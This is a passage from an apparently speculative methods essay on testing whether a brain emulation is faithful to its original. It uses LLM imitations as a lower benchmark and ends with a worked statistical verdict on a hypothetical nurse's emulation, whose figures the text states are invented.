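A model given no information about a person was almost as accurate as one given hundreds of her answers. The correlations are more informative than the accuracy figures. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people, separately for each question, so predicting the popular answer for everyone doesn't raise them. Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each person, which rewards predicting popular answers and partly explains their much higher figures.

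In all four datasets that *Item-Mean Surrogates* examined, predicting the average answer to each question was more accurate than using the AI. Once the averages were subtracted, people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of the stable part of their responses to particular questions, such as a liking for jazz or a dislike of cilantro, while the AI recovered about 10 per cent. An examiner who scores an emulation's answers this way can therefore place it within the wide gap between these two benchmarks.

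Newer results are mixed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that imitations can reproduce the average results of experiments while revealing little about who differs from the average, and that newer models and fuller records did not reliably fix this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same for personality questionnaires, with GPT-4 as a partial exception. But *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) imitated 500 members of a German household panel and got a correlation of 0.59 across people. The panel covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where a person's answer to one question may reveal their answer to another.

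An imitation's accuracy depends on the questions, so the examiner should measure it on the original's own battery. Before the scan, an assistant could build an imitation from a long interview, her messages and half of her baseline answers, and have it predict the other half. The assistant should also test simple statistical models, because in *Item-Mean Surrogates* a model trained on other people's answers to the same questions predicted individual differences in the Twin-2K-500 data better than the AI did. If the brain spends decades in storage, the examiner should repeat the test with the best AI available when the emulation starts, because better imitations will probably have raised the lower benchmark.

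A pass is stronger evidence that an emulation is faithful when an imitation is less likely to pass the same test. If a faithful emulation would pass a questionnaire 90 per cent of the time and an imitation 80 per cent, the faithful emulation is only about 1.1 times as likely to pass. If the faithful emulation would also pass a set of real choices 90 per cent of the time, but the imitation only 10 per cent, the faithful emulation is nine times as likely to pass.

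The most useful questions are those that the original person answers in a way an AI would not predict. In one of Toubia and colleagues' questions, people could take a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10 per cent risk. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of their imitations did. If the original refused every time and her emulation does too, their agreement is better evidence than agreement on a question that most people answer sensibly.

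### False alarms in a long battery

If an examiner runs 20 independent tests that each have a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a perfect emulation has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A usual remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests, as Peng and colleagues did for their 164 outcomes. With 20 tests, this would lower each test's false alarm rate to 0.25 per cent but raise the smallest change it can detect by about half.

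Counting the alarms avoids that drawback. A perfect emulation would set off four or more of the 20 alarms less than 2 per cent of the time, so four alarms are a good reason to suspect a fault. Because one bad mood can affect several measures, the examiner should also count how many alarms each baseline session sets off when compared with the others.

Equivalence tests have the opposite problem, because adding more of them makes it very hard for a faithful emulation to pass them all. It doesn't make it easier for a damaged one, which still has to pass on the damaged measure. A perfect emulation with a 77 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent measures would pass them all about once in 200 attempts. It is better to choose a few headline measures before the scan and test them thoroughly. With six measures and a 96 per cent chance on each, a perfect emulation would pass them all about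 77 per cent of the time.

### Adding up the evidence

The examiner can also ask how much better the emulation's whole profile fits the original than it fits somebody else. Suppose the original scored 1.5 SDs above average for patience, on a measure with a test-retest correlation of 0.67. A faithful emulation should then score about 1.0, with an SD of 0.74, while a random stranger should score about 0, with an SD of 1. A score of 1.2 is therefore 2.7 times as likely from a faithful emulation as from a stranger, and a score of −0.5 is five times as likely from a stranger as from a faithful emulation.

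It is convenient to count such evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. For scores that follow a bell curve, the average yield from a faithful emulation is

bits per measure = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

which gives 0.43 bits when r is 0.67. Ten independent measures give 4.3 bits, and 2 to the power of 4.3 is about 20, so on average they favour the original over a stranger by 20 to 1. Results vary a lot around that average, and about 7 per cent of faithful emulations would look more like the stranger.

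Unreliable measures add very little evidence. A risk task with a correlation of 0.25 yields 0.05 bits, so nine such tasks equal one measure of patience. Repeating good measures helps much more. Averaging four sessions on each side would yield 1.14 bits from each of the ten measures, and together they would favour the original by about 2,600 to 1.

Correlated measures partly repeat the same information, so an examiner who treated them as independent would overstate the evidence. Once the examiner knows that the emulation is as generous as its original in one game, a match in a similar game is less surprising. If the traits behind the ten measures all correlated with one another at 0.5, one session on each side would give 3.2 bits (odds of about 9 to 1) instead of 4.3.

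For most purposes, the examiner also needs to distinguish a faithful copy from a damaged one, rather than from a stranger. Nobody doubts whose brain the technicians scanned, and a damaged copy would still have most of the original's traits. Suppose a fault makes the emulation less patient by 0.59 SDs, the average shift in the L-DOPA experiment, and changes nothing else. The other nine measures would fit a faithful copy and a damaged one equally well. The patience measure would provide 0.46 bits of evidence on average, or odds of 1.4 to 1, and only if the examiner already suspected that fault. An emulation whose profile fits the original 2,600 times better than a stranger could therefore still have lost one of the things she cared about most.

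### A verdict on one emulation

Suppose a 61-year-old nurse chooses six headline measures before her scan and sets a limit for each. She completes ten sessions, and her emulation completes seven in its first eight weeks. An imitation built from an interview and her messages takes the same battery. The examiner, the nurse and her lawyer have agreed on these rules:

- The emulation passes if it shows equivalence on all six measures, including at least two that the imitation does not pass.
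- It fails if it fails any measure, after a correction for six tests, and its new circumstances do not explain the change.
- Any other result is undecided.

All the results are invented, but the interval widths are based on each measure's retest correlation. For the real gifts, they are based on the nurse's own variation of about $4 between sessions.

| Measure | Emulation minus original | 90% interval | Limit | Result | Imitation passes? |
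|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social value slider | −2° | −7° to 3° | 10° | Pass | Yes |
| Patience | 0.1 SD | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 | Pass | No |
| Choices between gambles and sure sums | 0.3 SD | −0.4 to 1.0 | 0.8 | Undecided | No |
| Concern for moral norms | −0.2 SD | −0.5 to 0.1 | 0.8 | Pass | Yes |
| Stated importance of caring for others | 0.1 SD | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.8 | Pass | Yes |
| Real gifts to charity, out of $50 shared with her brother | −$13 | −$16.50 to −$9.50 | $8 | Fail | No |

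The emulation fails. It sends the charity $17 on average, while the nurse sent $30. The gap is more than six times its standard error, so correcting for six tests doesn't change the result, and the whole interval for the gap lies above the $8 limit she set. Her brother is no poorer than before, the emulation still thinks well of the charity, and a second emulation from the same scan sends $29.

Averaging the six results would have hidden the problem. The emulation matches the nurse on four measures, but the imitation also passed three of those, so only the match on patience is strong evidence. The emulation describes itself as caring and divides imaginary money as she did, but gives much less than she did when the money is real. An examiner would expect this pattern from an emulation with accurate memories and a motivational error.

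If the emulation had sent the charity $27, the interval for the gap would run from −$6.50 to $0.50, and this measure would pass. The gambles would still leave the verdict undecided. Their retest correlation is only 0.25, so even a perfect emulation would have had less than a one in five chance of passing that measure after seven sessions.

The examiner could then run more sessions of gambles. If the gap stayed at 0.3 SDs, the interval would just fit inside the limit after about 50 sessions, and the emulation would pass. The agreed rules have to set the number of extra sessions, because an examiner who kept testing until the interval happened to fit would pass too many damaged emulations. The sessions would also have to fall on 50 different days, so rerunning the emulation from the same saved morning would not count.
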